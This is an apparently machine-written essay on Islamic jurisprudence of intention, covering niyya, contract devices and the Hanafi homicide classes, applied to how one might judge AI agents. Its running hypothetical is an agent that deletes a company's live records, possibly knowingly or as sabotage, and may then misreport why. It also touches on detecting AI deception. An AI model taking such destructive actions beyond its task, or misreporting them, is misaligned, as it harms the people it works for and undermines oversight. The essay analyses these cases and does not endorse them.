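# What Islamic legal theory of intention offers for judging AI agents' actions

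## Intention in Islamic law and the question about AI agents

For more than a thousand years, Muslim jurists have debated when to judge an act by what the doer meant, when to rely on outward signs of that intention, and when to consider only the harm. The detailed theory they developed covers prayer, sales, marriage, killing and accidental damage. A similar debate has now started about AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as files, browsers and accounts. When an agent does damage, people want to know whether it meant to. It is unclear whether that question has an answer, or whether anyone needs one to decide who should pay.

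### Fiqh and its schools

Islamic law as jurists work it out is called *fiqh*, which literally means comprehension. Vogel (2008), in *Shari‘a as Law and Legal System*, distinguishes it from Sharia, God's own perfect law, which Muslims find in the Qur'an and in the example of the Prophet Muhammad. Fiqh is the human attempt to determine what that law requires, and humans make mistakes and disagree. Vogel illustrates how jurists deal with this using the example of a believer alone in the wilderness who has to pray towards Mecca but doesn't know which way it is. He makes his best guess, and his prayer is valid even if he later learns that he was facing the wrong way.

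Islamic law developed far more through the opinions of scholars than through statutes or court precedents. In Sunni Islam, the larger of the religion's two main branches, the followers of a few early scholars formed schools of law and developed systematic doctrines over generations. Four of these schools survive: the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. They often disagree, but each accepts the others as legitimate.

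### The words for intention

*Intent in Islamic Law* (Powers, 2006), the first extensive study of the subject across all the main areas of the law, argues that jurists treat intent as a defining element of many acts but use various terms for it. A 2007 review of the book, published under the same title, notes that even the same jurist may use one word for the intention that makes an act a ritual and another for the intention behind a killing. It adds that looking for one concept of intent is difficult in a tradition where four schools accept each other's methods.

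*Niyya* is the aim of the heart that determines which act a person is performing, above all in worship. *A Comparative Analysis of the Concept of Intention (Niyyah)* (Najibi, Sawari and Suhaimi, 2025) gives several examples. The noon and afternoon prayers each have four cycles of the same movements, so an onlooker could not tell from the movements which one a worshipper was performing. The worshipper's niyya determines which prayer it is. A day without food is a fast only if the person means it for God. Money for the poor counts as zakat, the obligatory alms, only if the giver means it as zakat, so someone who gives it purely to lower a tax bill has not paid zakat. The niyya must come before the act or along with it. It is held in the heart, and although some jurists recommend saying it aloud, nobody has to.

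*Qasd*, or purpose, is a wider term than niyya and covers whatever a person aims at in a contract, a statement or a deed. Jurists define niyya itself as a qasd of the heart. In the law of wrongs, *'amd* is a deliberate act, above all a deliberate killing, and *khata'* is a mistake, meaning a wrong result that the doer did not aim at. A mistake can come from a slip, as when a hunter aims at a deer and the arrow hits a man, or from a false belief, as when he aims at a man he takes for a deer. The punishment for a killing depends on whether it was 'amd or khata'.

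Much of this rests on a short saying of the Prophet: "Actions are but by intentions", in the translation at Hadith Unlocked. The saying adds that each person will have only what he intended, and gives emigration as an example. The early Muslims left Mecca for Medina, a move of great religious merit. Two people could make that journey, one for the sake of God and His Messenger and the other for worldly gain or to marry a particular woman, and an observer could not tell them apart. The first is credited with emigrating for God and the second only with emigrating for the money or the marriage, though nothing in the saying makes him a sinner.

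The scope of the saying depends partly on the translation. *Sahih al-Bukhari 1*, which opens the most revered Sunni collection, mentions only the worldly traveller, and its English text refers to "the reward of deeds". *Sahih al-Bukhari 5070* mentions both travellers and also refers to rewards. The Arabic that Hadith Unlocked prints has no word for reward. A saying about reward describes how God will treat people and gives a judge little to work with, whereas jurists can build law on a saying about actions as such. Jurists did build on this one, which Najibi and colleagues describe as foundational in all the Sunni schools and as the source of a general maxim that matters are determined by their objectives. The maxim appears in the second and third articles of the Majalla, the Ottoman civil code of the 1870s.

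### Before God and before a judge

A judge cannot directly observe what someone intends. In *Sahih al-Bukhari 7169*, the Prophet tells people who bring him disputes that he is only human, that one side may argue more convincingly than the other, and that he rules "according to what I hear". If he mistakenly awards one man what belongs to another, the winner must not take it, because it is "only a piece of Fire".

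Jurists applied the same division to court rulings. Vogel describes a ruling as binding people in the *zahir*, the outward realm of words, conduct and circumstances that a court can observe, but not in the *batin*, the inner realm of conscience. A litigant who merely holds a different view of the law must still obey. But according to most scholars, a litigant who knows for certain that the judge was wrong must resist the judgment, and if he won, he may not profit from it.

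So an act can be sinful and carry no liability. The smooth talker who wins another man's property in court still answers to God. A stranger case is the husband who pronounces divorce three times in a single sitting. Vogel explains that he has done something forbidden if he meant three divorces, but has lawfully pronounced one if he was only repeating himself. Only the husband knows which he meant, and all four schools decided to count it as three regardless. Vogel concedes that this is paradoxical, since courts end up enforcing the most sinful version of events, but it stops a husband from changing his account of his intention to gain an advantage over his wife and the court. It also looks hard on a couple where the husband really was repeating himself, though presumably the jurists thought this was justified.

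*Daman*, the duty to make good a loss, can also fall on someone who did nothing wrong. AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, report that classical jurists recognised people who are liable but not sinful, sinful but not liable, or both. They add that whoever directly causes harm is liable even if the act was not forbidden. Someone who stumbles in a shop and breaks a jar has not sinned, but still owes the price of the jar.

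The Hanafis explained why the two levels differ by distinguishing two kinds of protection against being wronged, according to the law professor Mohammad Fadel in Contending Modernities' *Islamic Law, Secularization, and Modernity*. People have moral inviolability as servants of God, who vindicates it on the Day of Judgment. They also have remedial inviolability as material beings who can lose things of value, and a political society secures it by giving victims a remedy in this life. On this account, a court that awards compensation repairs a loss and leaves the state of the wrongdoer's soul to God.

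The judge disregards intention in both the divorce case and the broken jar case, but for different reasons. The husband's intention would be relevant to the divorce, but the judge cannot trust anyone to report it. In the jar case, the judge does not need to know the intention at all. A reliable way of discovering people's intentions would therefore remove the reason for the divorce rule but leave the jar rule unchanged.

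### AI agents and the deleted records

An AI agent works in a loop. The model picks an action, such as listing the files in a folder. Software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then picks the next action. A person sets the goal, but often no person chooses the steps. In *The Phantom Agent*, a law article on AI and intent, Gervais and Nay (2026) observe that such systems form plans and intermediate goals that no one specified in advance, and that their internal decision processes are opaque even to their designers.

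Evidence of why an AI agent did something can come from its conduct, its stated reasons and its internals. Stated reasons are what the model writes about why it acts, either in its reasoning before the act or in an explanation afterwards. Internals are the numerical activity inside the model, which researchers read and alter to learn what drives its output. Stated reasons resemble a party's own testimony, which jurists know well. Internals have no obvious legal counterpart, because judges could never measure what happened inside a defendant. Whether internals resemble the heart that God sees is a difficult modern question.

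In a hypothetical case, a company tells an AI agent to free disk space by clearing test data. The agent deletes the company's live customer records, causing a loss of $100,000, then writes an explanation of what it did. Nobody disputes the instruction, the deletion or the loss, but it is unclear why the agent deleted the live records. It may have mistaken them for test data, or it may have detected that they were live and deleted them anyway because that freed the most space. The same command would cause the same loss in either case, and the agent's explanation might not be accurate.

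Western criminal law sorts such possibilities by *mens rea*, the mental element that many crimes require. The *Model Penal Code*, an American template for criminal statutes, has four grades. A human engineer in the agent's place acts purposely if destroying the records is her conscious object. She acts knowingly if she only wants the disk space but is practically certain that the records will go. She acts recklessly if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that she is wiping live data, and negligently if she should have noticed that risk but did not. In both cases the lapse must be gross. Where an offence does not specify a grade, negligence is not enough. The first three grades describe something she is aware of, while negligence describes a lack of awareness. Courts can no more observe awareness than a Muslim judge could, so they infer it from conduct and context,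 as Gervais and Nay stress. The grades match the Arabic terms only loosely. Purpose is close to 'amd and an honest mix-up is close to khata', but recklessness does not fit well under either.

### How little jurists have said about it

Very little writing seems to apply the Islamic theory of intention to AI agents themselves. Muslim scholars have discussed AI a good deal, but mostly to ask which human is liable. Ashaari, Subri and colleagues (2026), in *Kerangka Fiqh bagi Kecerdasan Buatan dalam Islam*, reviewed 33 papers on AI from the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's session in Doha in May 2025 and analysed them under five headings: legal capacity, responsibility, liability to compensate, imitation of God's creation, and alteration of God's creation. Intention has no heading of its own and appears under legal capacity, as one of the things an AI lacks. Most of the scholars declined to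 recognise AI as a legal subject. AbuTaleb and colleagues likewise class AI as a tool, and hold the people who design, deploy and use it liable.

A few works consider whether a machine can have niyya and conclude that it cannot. In *Autonomous Warfare and Moral Dilemmas*, Saputra and Daipon (2026) argue that an AI weapon such as a drone has no soul or understanding, so the sin of a wrongful killing falls on people. *Kalām, Humans and AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from theology rather than law. In finance, *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence and Its Adoption* mentions the absence of intention or will when software trades by itself, and leaves responsibility with accountable humans or legal entities. These works focus on what a machine is, and there has been little discussion of how a jurist might infer an agent's purpose from evidence, although fiqh probably has more to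 offer there. Comparisons between classical doctrine and AI agents are therefore modern analogies unless a named author makes them, and no jurist has endorsed them.

### Four views

Four positions in fiqh bear on the deleted records. One is to judge an act by the purpose behind it, so the agent's aim would be the first thing to establish. Another is to judge intention only by outward signs, such as the instruction the agent received and the commands it ran. On the third view, whoever caused the harm must pay regardless of intention, so somebody may owe the company 100,000 dollars even if the deletion was an innocent mistake. On the fourth, only a legally accountable person (*mukallaf*) can intend in the sense that matters. A *mukallaf* is a sane adult whom the law addresses with commands and prohibitions, which an AI agent is not.

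Jurists apply different views of intention to different matters, so in fiqh these views are not simply rivals, though people arguing about AI often treat their counterparts as competing theories. Worship depends on the inward niyya. In contracts and other dealings between people, Fadel says, the law considers only the intentions that the parties make manifest, though jurists argue about how much room that leaves for purpose. Penalties for killing depend on whether the act was deliberate. Compensation for lost property can be owed whatever the person intended. A single jurist can tell a man that his alms do not count because he lacked the niyya, hold him to the plain words of a sale, and make him pay for a jar he broke by accident, without contradicting himself. By the same reasoning, someone could conclude that a human being owes the company its 100,000 dollars without knowing whether the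 agent deleted the records on purpose.

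## First view: judge an act by the purpose behind it

The case for judging by purpose is strongest when two acts look exactly alike. A man who washes his face, arms and feet may be cooling off, or he may be performing ablution, the washing that Muslims do before they pray. *قاعدة النية*, islam.wiki's introduction to the maxim that matters are determined by their objectives, uses this example and concludes that washing to cool off is not ablution. The washing looks the same either way, so any difference has to come from the man's purpose.

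The Hanafis disagree about this example. They accept the wash as a valid ablution even if the man only wanted to cool down, because water cleans regardless of his intention. But when there is no water and a worshipper wipes his face and hands with clean dust instead, the Hanafis require niyya, since dust doesn't clean. All four schools require it for the prayer itself.

### Intention as part of the act

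Powers argues that the jurists saw intention (niyya) as part of an act, rather than something that comes before the act and sets it off. In ritual, intention also defines the act. Mohyddin Yahia explains in a review of Powers's book that without niyya, a prayer would be a stream of gestures and postures.

Powers explains this with the philosopher John Searle's distinction between a prior intention and an intention in action. A prior intention comes before the deed and may never lead to one, since people forget or change their minds. Someone who acts on the spur of the moment has no prior intention but still acts intentionally, as the philosopher John McDowell (2011) points out. On Powers's reading, ritual requires a prior intention because the worshipper did not design the prayer and could go through it like an automaton. The jurists therefore make him commit beforehand to performing this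 particular prayer for God.

Yahia is not fully convinced. The jurists also require the intention to last until the prayer ends, which is odd if niyya is only a decision to begin. Powers answers that this only means the intention must not switch to another object. Yahia thinks niyya involves sustained attention, which fiqh leaves other disciplines to describe. The disagreement matters for any comparison with machines, because a program could keep the same goal throughout a task without attending to anything in Yahia's sense. Formal theories of AI describe intentions that don't require such attention. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025), for example, describes one type of intention as a commitment that holds only while the payoff stays above a set level, so an unexpected drawback or a temptation can end it.

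### Contracts and the Majalla

Kamali writes in *Qawaid al Fiqh* that the maxim about objectives is one of the broadest in fiqh and that the schools generally agree on it. They agree less about what it means for contracts. *The New Legalities of Islamic Contractual Interpretation* cites two medieval Maliki jurists who differ in emphasis. Al-Shatibi held that purposes count in dealings between people as well as in worship. Al-Qarafi held that worship earns nothing without a sound niyya, but that dealings between people bring their worldly benefits whatever the parties intend. For example, paying a debt settles it even if the debtor pays only to avoid embarrassment.

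The Majalla favors purpose, at least in its wording. In the English of the *Ottoman Civil Code*, Article 2 makes the effect of a transaction conform to its object. Article 3 gives what the parties to a contract intend and mean more weight than the words they use, and its example is a sale with a right of redemption. Suppose an owner who needs money sells his house for 1,000, on terms that he can have it back whenever he returns the 1,000. Article 3 gives this sale the force of a pledge, so the buyer is really a lender who holds the house as security and cannot sell it to someone else as an owner could.

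The right of redemption is one of the agreed terms, so a judge can see what the parties are doing without guessing at anything hidden. The drafters worked mainly from Hanafi law, which usually judges contracts by their outward terms. They also warned that a judge could not decide a case on these maxims without more explicit authority.

### A loan in the form of two sales

A case is harder to judge when the terms don't state the purpose. Suppose a man wants 100 in cash and a merchant is willing to lend it for a year at 20 percent. Islamic law forbids *riba*, which includes interest on a loan. So the merchant sells him a bale of cloth for 120, payable in a year, and immediately buys it back for 100 in cash. The man now has 100 and owes 120, as if he had borrowed at interest, though on paper the two have only bought and sold cloth.

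Jurists call this arrangement *bay' al-'ina*. It is a standard example of a legal device, or *hila*. *Early Juristic Approaches to the Application of Hiyal* defines a *hila* as a means of getting something, usually covertly, though the word can also refer to a prudent and wise means. Three of the four schools reject the double sale as a way around the ban on riba. They include the Hanafis, despite that school's usual formalism. A few Hanafis, including the early authority Abu Yusuf, allowed it.

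The Malikis prohibit transactions that commonly lead to something forbidden, a doctrine called blocking the means. People often use this pair of sales to lend at interest, so a Maliki jurist can void it without proving what these particular parties wanted. The Hanbali jurist Ibn Taymiyya and his student Ibn al-Qayyim, both writing in the fourteenth century, objected to the purpose itself. According to islam.wiki's *الحيل الفقهية والرد عليها*, Ibn al-Qayyim wrote a long polemic against devices that meet the law's formal conditions while defeating its intent, and regarded them as a corruption. Ibn al-Qayyim also records that Ibn Taymiyya refused to allow a variant in which the borrower sells the cloth to a third person for cash. Ibn Taymiyya argued that this borrower suffers the same harm as under riba, plus the trouble and expense of trading in cloth he never wanted, so a law that forbade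 the plain loan but permitted this variant would be allowing the greater harm.

If only a contract's form mattered, anyone could lend at interest by doing a little extra paperwork, and the ban on interest would have no other effect. This is probably the best argument in contract law for the purpose view.

Al-Shafi'i, the founder of the Shafi'i school, upheld the double sale anyway. He treated the buy-back as a separate sale, valid at a lower or a higher price, for cash or on credit. *The New Legalities* quotes his reasoning from a related case, in which a man buys a sword intending to kill with it. The intention is wrong, but the sale stands, because contracts take effect according to their manifest content. Al-Shafi'i also refused to let jurists infer people's hidden intentions from their habits or occupations. One advantage of this position is that it protects people who make the same trades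 innocently. A woman who buys a horse on credit for 120, decides a week later that she can't keep it and sells it back to the dealer for 100 has done nothing underhand, but her figures are the same as the borrower's, so a rule against the whole type of transaction would catch her too.

The Malikis and Hanbalis, who look at purpose, have their own safeguard. They void a contract for a forbidden purpose only if the other party knew of that purpose or had strong evidence of it. In the cloth case, both parties know the purpose.

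In 2010 the Malaysian central bank's council of Sharia scholars cited al-Shafi'i when it approved the double sale for Islamic banks. The rules require two separate sets of documents, signed at different times, with no promise to buy back. *The New Legalities* points out the irony that al-Shafi'i accepted the sales because nothing connected them, while a standard procedure for carrying out one after the other is fairly good evidence of a connection.

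### Formal definitions for AI agents

Computer scientists have tried to define purpose precisely enough to apply to a machine. Comparing their definitions with the law of niyya or of legal devices is a modern analogy, but both the definitions and the law deal with cases where the same outward conduct could serve different purposes.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) builds on English and American criminal law. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its act could cause it, and aimed at it. The result need not be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still intends to hit. Necessary steps towards an intended result are also intended, so someone who bribes a mayor to expose corruption has intended to corrupt an official. Side effects are classed separately,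 as oblique intent.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intends an effect if it would lose its reason for acting once something else had guaranteed that effect. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would stop watering them, so she intends their growth.

In symbols, let *a* be the act, *b* an alternative and *o* an effect of *a*. EU(*a*) is the expected utility of *a*, meaning how good the agent expects the results to be by its own standards. EU(*b* | *o*) is the expected utility of *b* if *o* is going to happen regardless. In the simplest case the agent intends *o* when, for some alternative *b*,

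EU(*b*) < EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b* | *o*).

The left half means that the agent prefers *a* as things stand, and the right half means that this preference disappears once *o* is guaranteed. The full definition compares whole policies, which are rules for choosing actions in different circumstances, and it fixes effects only in the circumstances where the agent's choice made a difference. If a user falls asleep with a video app running, the app's algorithm gets watch time it did not intend, because the user would have "watched" whatever it recommended. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes, as the agent sees the world.

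### The deleted records

Suppose the agent that deleted the live customer records values the freed disk space at 10 and is indifferent to the company's data. Deleting the folder is worth 10 to it, and leaving the folder alone is worth 0. A saboteur that values the company's loss at 10 and is indifferent to disk space would make the same choice for the same 10 points. The table shows what leaving the folder alone would be worth to each agent if a given effect of the deletion were going to happen anyway. Where that value reaches 10, the agent intended the effect.

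| What happens anyway | Agent that wants space | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Someone frees the same space elsewhere | 10 | 0 |
| Someone else removes the folder for good | 10 | 10 |
| The records become unreadable but still fill the disk | 0 | 10 |

The agent that wants space intends to free space, while the saboteur intends the company to lose its data. Neither intends the other's result, but both intend to remove the folder, because that is the means to what each wants. Whether the agent that wants space intended the harm therefore depends on how one describes the harm. It intended "removing the customer folder" but not "leaving the company without its data", since it would have achieved its purpose equally well if the company had kept a backup.

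Mixed motives complicate this. Kashani, in *On Intention* (translated 2021), distinguishes acts with a single motive, acts with two motives that would each be enough alone, and acts with two motives that are enough only together. Kashani was a seventeenth-century Shi'i scholar and was not thinking about utilities, but the distinction exposes a weakness in the simple test. Suppose an agent values the space at 6 and the company's loss at 6, and subtracts 2 for the effort of deleting. Deleting is then worth 10. If the space is guaranteed, leaving the folder alone is worth only 6, so the agent still deletes for the sake of the loss, and the test suggests that it did not intend the space. By the same reasoning, it also seems not to have intended the loss, even though either effect was reason enough to delete. Ward and colleagues avoid this by allowing the test to guarantee several effects together.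 With both guaranteed, leaving the folder alone is worth 12, so the agent would not delete, and it counts as intending both. They also require the smallest set of effects that changes the agent's choice, which excludes irrelevant side effects.

### Testing for purpose by changing the world

An agent's utilities can't be observed directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of the test that uses only behaviour. An experimenter guarantees the effect in advance and watches whether the agent acts differently. They apply this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through obstacles to a coin at the far right of the level. An onlooker could not tell whether the trained agent was aiming for the coin or for the end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end, so it had not been aiming for the coin.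 An agent trained with coins in many different places went to the coin wherever it was.

With software, people can often run the same task again with one thing changed. A judge could never do this with the two emigrants to Medina, because nobody can rerun the journey without the woman one of them hoped to marry and see whether he still sets out.

Ward and colleagues tried the same approach on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They instructed it to get a user to say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. The hints stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user said "apple". This fits the definition well, but the experimenters had given the model its goal, so the trial provides little evidence about purposes that nobody supplied. The behavioural test is also guaranteed to match an agent's real reasons only if the agent always chooses the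 best available policy, however its surroundings change. It is unclear how close language models come to this.

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) measures intention by degree, using an "intention quotient" that compares how likely an agent made an outcome with the least and the most likely it could have made it. If the agent could have kept the chance of losing the records down to 2% or pushed it up to 98%, and its conduct put it at 95%, the quotient is (95 − 2) / (98 − 2), or about 0.97. When one incident is inconclusive, the method generates similar scenarios and checks those too. But a high score is weaker evidence of purpose than it looks. The agent that wants space and the saboteur would both score 0.97, because both make the loss nearly certain. The extra scenarios could separate them only if, in some, deleting the records freed no space.

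### Effects foreseen but not aimed at

Most people would think it much worse if the agent knew the records were live than if it mistook them for test data. But under Ward and colleagues' test, the agent did not intend the company's loss in either case, because it only wanted the space.

They accept this kind of result. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will destroy Alice's car, and they say he did not intend to destroy the car. Many philosophers would agree. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which follows the philosopher Michael Bratman, likewise holds that agents need not intend all the side effects they expect. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses a test on which an agent intends an effect if it would regard its act as a failure without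 that effect. An agent that freed its disk space and then learned of a backup would not regard the deletion as a failure, so on this test, too, it did not intend the loss of the data.

Criminal law is stricter. Ashton's main example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't want the passengers dead, but he knows they will die if the plan works. This is oblique intent, and courts can treat it almost as seriously as direct intent. It applies even if the bomb is unreliable, because the test is how likely the deaths are if the bomb goes off. Unlike the pure purpose test, this definition distinguishes an agent that is 99% sure the folder is live, which obliquely intends the loss, from one that puts the chance at 2%, which does not.

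Ashton's definition of direct intent creates the opposite problem. It allows a court to infer an aim whenever the agent could foresee that an available alternative was less likely to cause the result. Read literally, this would also cover the agent with the 2% estimate, since it could have left the folder alone. Ashton defends the clause as reflecting what courts do when they cannot know what a defendant was thinking, but it comes close to treating every known risk as a purpose.

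The Malikis and Hanbalis also look beyond purpose to what a person knew. Someone who sells a sword to a man he knows is planning a murder presumably wants only the money, but he foresees the killing, and these schools void the sale because he knew. So even the jurists who give purpose the most weight in contracts attach consequences to knowledge, and people who want to judge AI agents by purpose probably need to do the same. Otherwise, they will have to say that an agent that knowingly deleted a company's records to free disk space meant no harm.

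### Unknown beliefs and utilities

The calculations above started from assumed figures. With a real agent, people see only the deletion and have to infer the values and beliefs behind it. Suppose a careful agent counts the loss of live records as −100 but thinks there is only a 2% chance that the folder is live. It expects 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 8 from deleting the folder and 0 from leaving it alone, so it deletes. An agent that is indifferent to the loss and knows the folder is live expects 10, so it also deletes. People can't tell from the deletion alone which agent did it.

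*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes this as a general problem with language models. People who study animals can at least assume that the animals want to feed, flee, fight and mate. A language model's goals and beliefs are often both uncertain, so many combinations of goals and beliefs fit the same behaviour. It is also unclear whether such models have stable goals at all.

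Rerunning the task with the folder labelled "live customer data" might help tell the two agents apart. The careful agent now expects 10 − 100 = −90 from deleting and leaves the folder alone, while the indifferent agent deletes it as before. But besides informing the agent, the label may make it more careful. Ward and colleagues had GPT-4 translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user already had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may instead not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, or may have known all along but given more weight to avoiding harm once the user named it. An agent that stops at the label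 "live customer data" could likewise have made an honest mistake the first time, or it could have known about the records and become careful only when someone mentioned them explicitly.

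## Second view: judge intention only by outward signs

When people cannot find out what someone believed or wanted, they can still look at what he did and the means he used. Muslim jurists worked this idea out in great detail for killings, where misjudging a man's intention could lead to his execution.

Fiqh treats a killing mainly as a wrong against the victim and his family. *Homicide in Islamic Law* (1951) compares it more to a modern tort, a wrong for which the injured side sues, than to a crime. The family brings the claim, and may forgive the killer or accept blood money (*diya*). They may demand his execution in retaliation (*qisas*) only if the killing was deliberate.

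### Five classes of killing

The early Hanafis recognised three classes of killing, and later jurists of the school added two. *Homicide and Islamic Criminal Law in 19th Century Muslim Jurisdictions* (Wright, 2019) and *Revaluing the Price of Blood* (Toft, 2020) both list all five.

| Class | Standard example | What the killer faces |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate (*'amd*) | He stabs a man with a sword | Retaliation, unless the family settles or forgives |
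| Quasi-deliberate (*shibh 'amd*) | He hits a man with a stick and the man dies | Heavier blood money |
| Mistaken (*khata'*) | He shoots a man he takes for a deer | Ordinary blood money |
| Equivalent to a mistake | He rolls over in his sleep and suffocates someone | Ordinary blood money |
| Indirect | He digs a hole in a public street and someone falls in | Blood money |

Al-Tahawi, a tenth-century Egyptian Hanafi, put ordinary blood money at the value of 100 female camels, twenty from each of five grades. For a quasi-deliberate killing, all 100 come from the most expensive grade. Wright traces this class of killing to a case that came before the Prophet. Two women of the Hudhayl tribe were fighting, and one threw a rock that killed the other and her unborn child. She had attacked on purpose, but the Prophet awarded heavier blood money, payable by her family, and did not suggest execution.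 Wright attributes this to the weapon, since a single rock doesn't usually kill.

Many Malikis don't recognize this middle category and treat an attack as either deliberate or a mistake. According to *Homicide in Islamic Law*, even the Malikis who accept the category usually allow retaliation.

### The weapon in place of the intention

The man with the sword and the man with the stick both attack on purpose, so a judge needs another way to distinguish them. Toft cites Damad Efendi, a seventeenth-century Ottoman judge, who wrote that intent is a matter of the heart and that nobody can determine it without a clear indicator. The Hanafis treat the weapon as that indicator.

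Abu Hanifa, the school's eighth-century founder, counted a killing as deliberate only if the killer used fire, a weapon, or something that cuts or pierces like a weapon, such as a sharpened stone. Aydın (2014) goes through the consequences in *Ebû Hanîfe’nin İman ve Kastın Tespitiyle İlgili Görüşlerinin Mukayesesi*. Under this rule, someone who crushes a man with a boulder, strangles him, drowns him or throws him off a cliff has not killed him deliberately. Hanafi jurists classify a killing with a shovel as deliberate if the iron blade struck the victim and quasi-deliberate if the wooden handle did, however hard the killer swung it.

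The rule wrongly imposes retaliation on some people who did not mean to kill and wrongly spares some who did. A man who means only to cut off someone's hand but slips and cuts the victim's neck faces retaliation, while one who pushes his enemy off a cliff does not. Al-Jassas, a tenth-century Hanafi, wrote that retaliation depends on the instrument and not on the aim of killing. Aydın (2018), in *Modern Hukukta ve Hanefî Mezhebinde Öldürme Türlerinin Maddî ve Manevî Unsurlar Açısından*, finds the same position in Ibn 'Abidin, a later Hanafi, who held that the killer must have aimed to strike but need not have aimed to kill.

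The Indian Hanafi 'Abd al-Hayy, whom Wright quotes, defended treating the weapon as a sign of intent, despite its known errors, by comparing it to a journey. Travellers may shorten their prayers because travel is hard, but nobody measures the hardship. The journey alone is enough, so presumably a man who travels in great comfort may shorten his prayers too. Similarly, a deadly weapon "takes the place of intent" because courts can establish the weapon but not the intent.

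Article 68 of the Majalla, the *Ottoman Civil Code*, states the general rule that in hidden matters, evidence of a thing stands in for the thing itself. The article is one of the ninety-nine maxims at the front of the code, and the drafters conceded that a few of these have exceptions. Article 68 is compatible with the Majalla's rule that purpose prevails over words in contracts, because a court that looks to purpose still needs evidence of it.

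English common law has its own deadly weapon doctrine, which Wright connects with the presumption that people intend the natural and probable consequences of their acts. Because this is only a presumption, it leaves room for other evidence of intention. Al-Jassas took a stronger position that excludes such evidence, because on his account the court is not trying to discover whether the killer aimed to kill.

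Toft goes further and suggests that intent in this part of the law measures how directly an act led to a death, rather than how guilty the killer was. The scale runs from the sword, the most direct, to the hole in the street. He imagines someone who playfully swings a sword at a friend, expecting him to parry, and kills him. Toft suspects that a court would have treated this as deliberate. He calls his reading "somewhat hypothetical" and has found no jurist who states it. It fits al-Jassas well but is harder to reconcile with Damad Efendi's remark about the heart. If Toft is right, the Hanafi classes are less useful than they look for grading an AI agent's guilt, and more useful for grading how directly its actions led to a harm.

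### The report of Usama ibn Zayd

The best-known argument for judging by outward signs comes from a report about Usama ibn Zayd, a companion of the Prophet. In battle, Usama killed an opponent who had just declared his faith in Islam. Usama thought the man had said it only because he was afraid to die. The Prophet rebuked him and asked whether he had split open the man's heart to look. Aydın's 2014 article cites al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century Shafi'i jurist, who drew from this report the general legal rule that people judge by what is outward and leave what is hidden to God.

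Aydın believes that texts of this kind influenced Abu Hanifa, who reasoned similarly about faith. Abu Hanifa held that anyone who professes Islam counts as a believer among other people, even if God knows he is an unbeliever. The evidence for this influence is circumstantial. The texts are about faith rather than killing, and the other schools knew them too but did not adopt the weapon rule.

The report about Usama supports some uses of outward signs better than others. If Usama had taken the man's words at face value, he would have spared him. The weapon rule spares the strangler, but it can also condemn a man who meant only to wound. The Prophet's question is a warning against killing someone on a guess about his heart, and it doesn't follow that an iron weapon is good enough evidence of intent to kill. The warning also rests on the assumption that nobody can look inside a person's heart,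 and a similar assumption may not be true of a machine.

### Rival signs

Abu Hanifa's two leading students, Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani, kept his method but accepted any means that ordinarily kills as a sign of intent. They classed killing someone with a millstone or a tent pole, or by throwing them off a cliff, as deliberate. They still did not class a killing with a small stick as deliberate, even if the killer aimed the blow at a vital organ.

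The Shafi'is and Hanbalis consider the circumstances as well as the instrument. Under Shafi'i law, a man who keeps hitting someone with a small stick until he dies has killed him deliberately, because the repetition is evidence that he meant to. Both schools also treat death from a single blow with a small stick as deliberate killing if the victim was frail, sick or very young. The Shafi'is also consider what the killer knew. If he throws someone into the water expecting him to swim out, but the wind then rises and the man drowns, the killing is quasi-deliberate. If he knew about the wind or the waves when he threw him in, it is deliberate.

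The Malikis ask what the people involved were doing. Suppose two men are wrestling or throwing things at each other, and one of them dies. If they were playing, the death is a mistake, and if they were fighting, it is deliberate. This test comes closest to asking about purpose directly, but a judge still has to tell play from fighting by outward signs, presumably what witnesses saw and heard.

Aydın thinks the other schools' use of several signs is sounder than Abu Hanifa's use of one, and it is probably more accurate. But Abu Hanifa's rule makes it harder for a judge to persuade himself that an execution is justified, which suited jurists who wanted doubt to count against the harshest punishments.

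### A bullet in Hyderabad

British officials in India disliked the weapon rule because it let many killers live. In 1790 Lord Cornwallis ordered courts to judge crimes by motive instead. Wright shows that judges still relied on the weapon. In one appeal from the 1870s, a police officer had hit his superior over the head with a heavy bamboo club. His lawyer argued that a man who wanted to kill would have brought something deadlier. The judge accepted that the officer had intended serious injury rather than death, and halved his seven-year sentence.

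In Hyderabad, which was under Muslim rule, the problem was a newer weapon. In the 1880s a government employee named Jay Singh shot his brother-in-law with lead bullets, and the man died the next day. Mufti Lutfullah, the city's most prominent scholar, ruled that the killing was only quasi-deliberate, so Jay Singh could not be executed. He relied on a test that some Hanafis used for deadly weapons, which was whether the weapon could sever parts of the body. Bullets failed this test because they make a small hole rather than taking off a limb as a sword can.

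According to Wright, the mufti used this test to keep a weapon out of the deliberate class, although jurists had introduced it to bring more weapons in. The mufti could easily have reached the opposite result, since al-Kasani, a twelfth-century Hanafi, had judged weapons by their material and treated lead like iron.

The judges disagreed so much about the mufti's opinion that Hyderabad's High Judicial Council stepped in and declared that killings with guns are deliberate. The head of the council argued that fire does not necessarily sever anything either, yet everyone agreed that killing with fire was deliberate. Another member found signs in three of the mufti's other opinions that he had been moving toward the opposite view. The council also named nine other scholars in Hyderabad's courts who already treated bullets as deadly.

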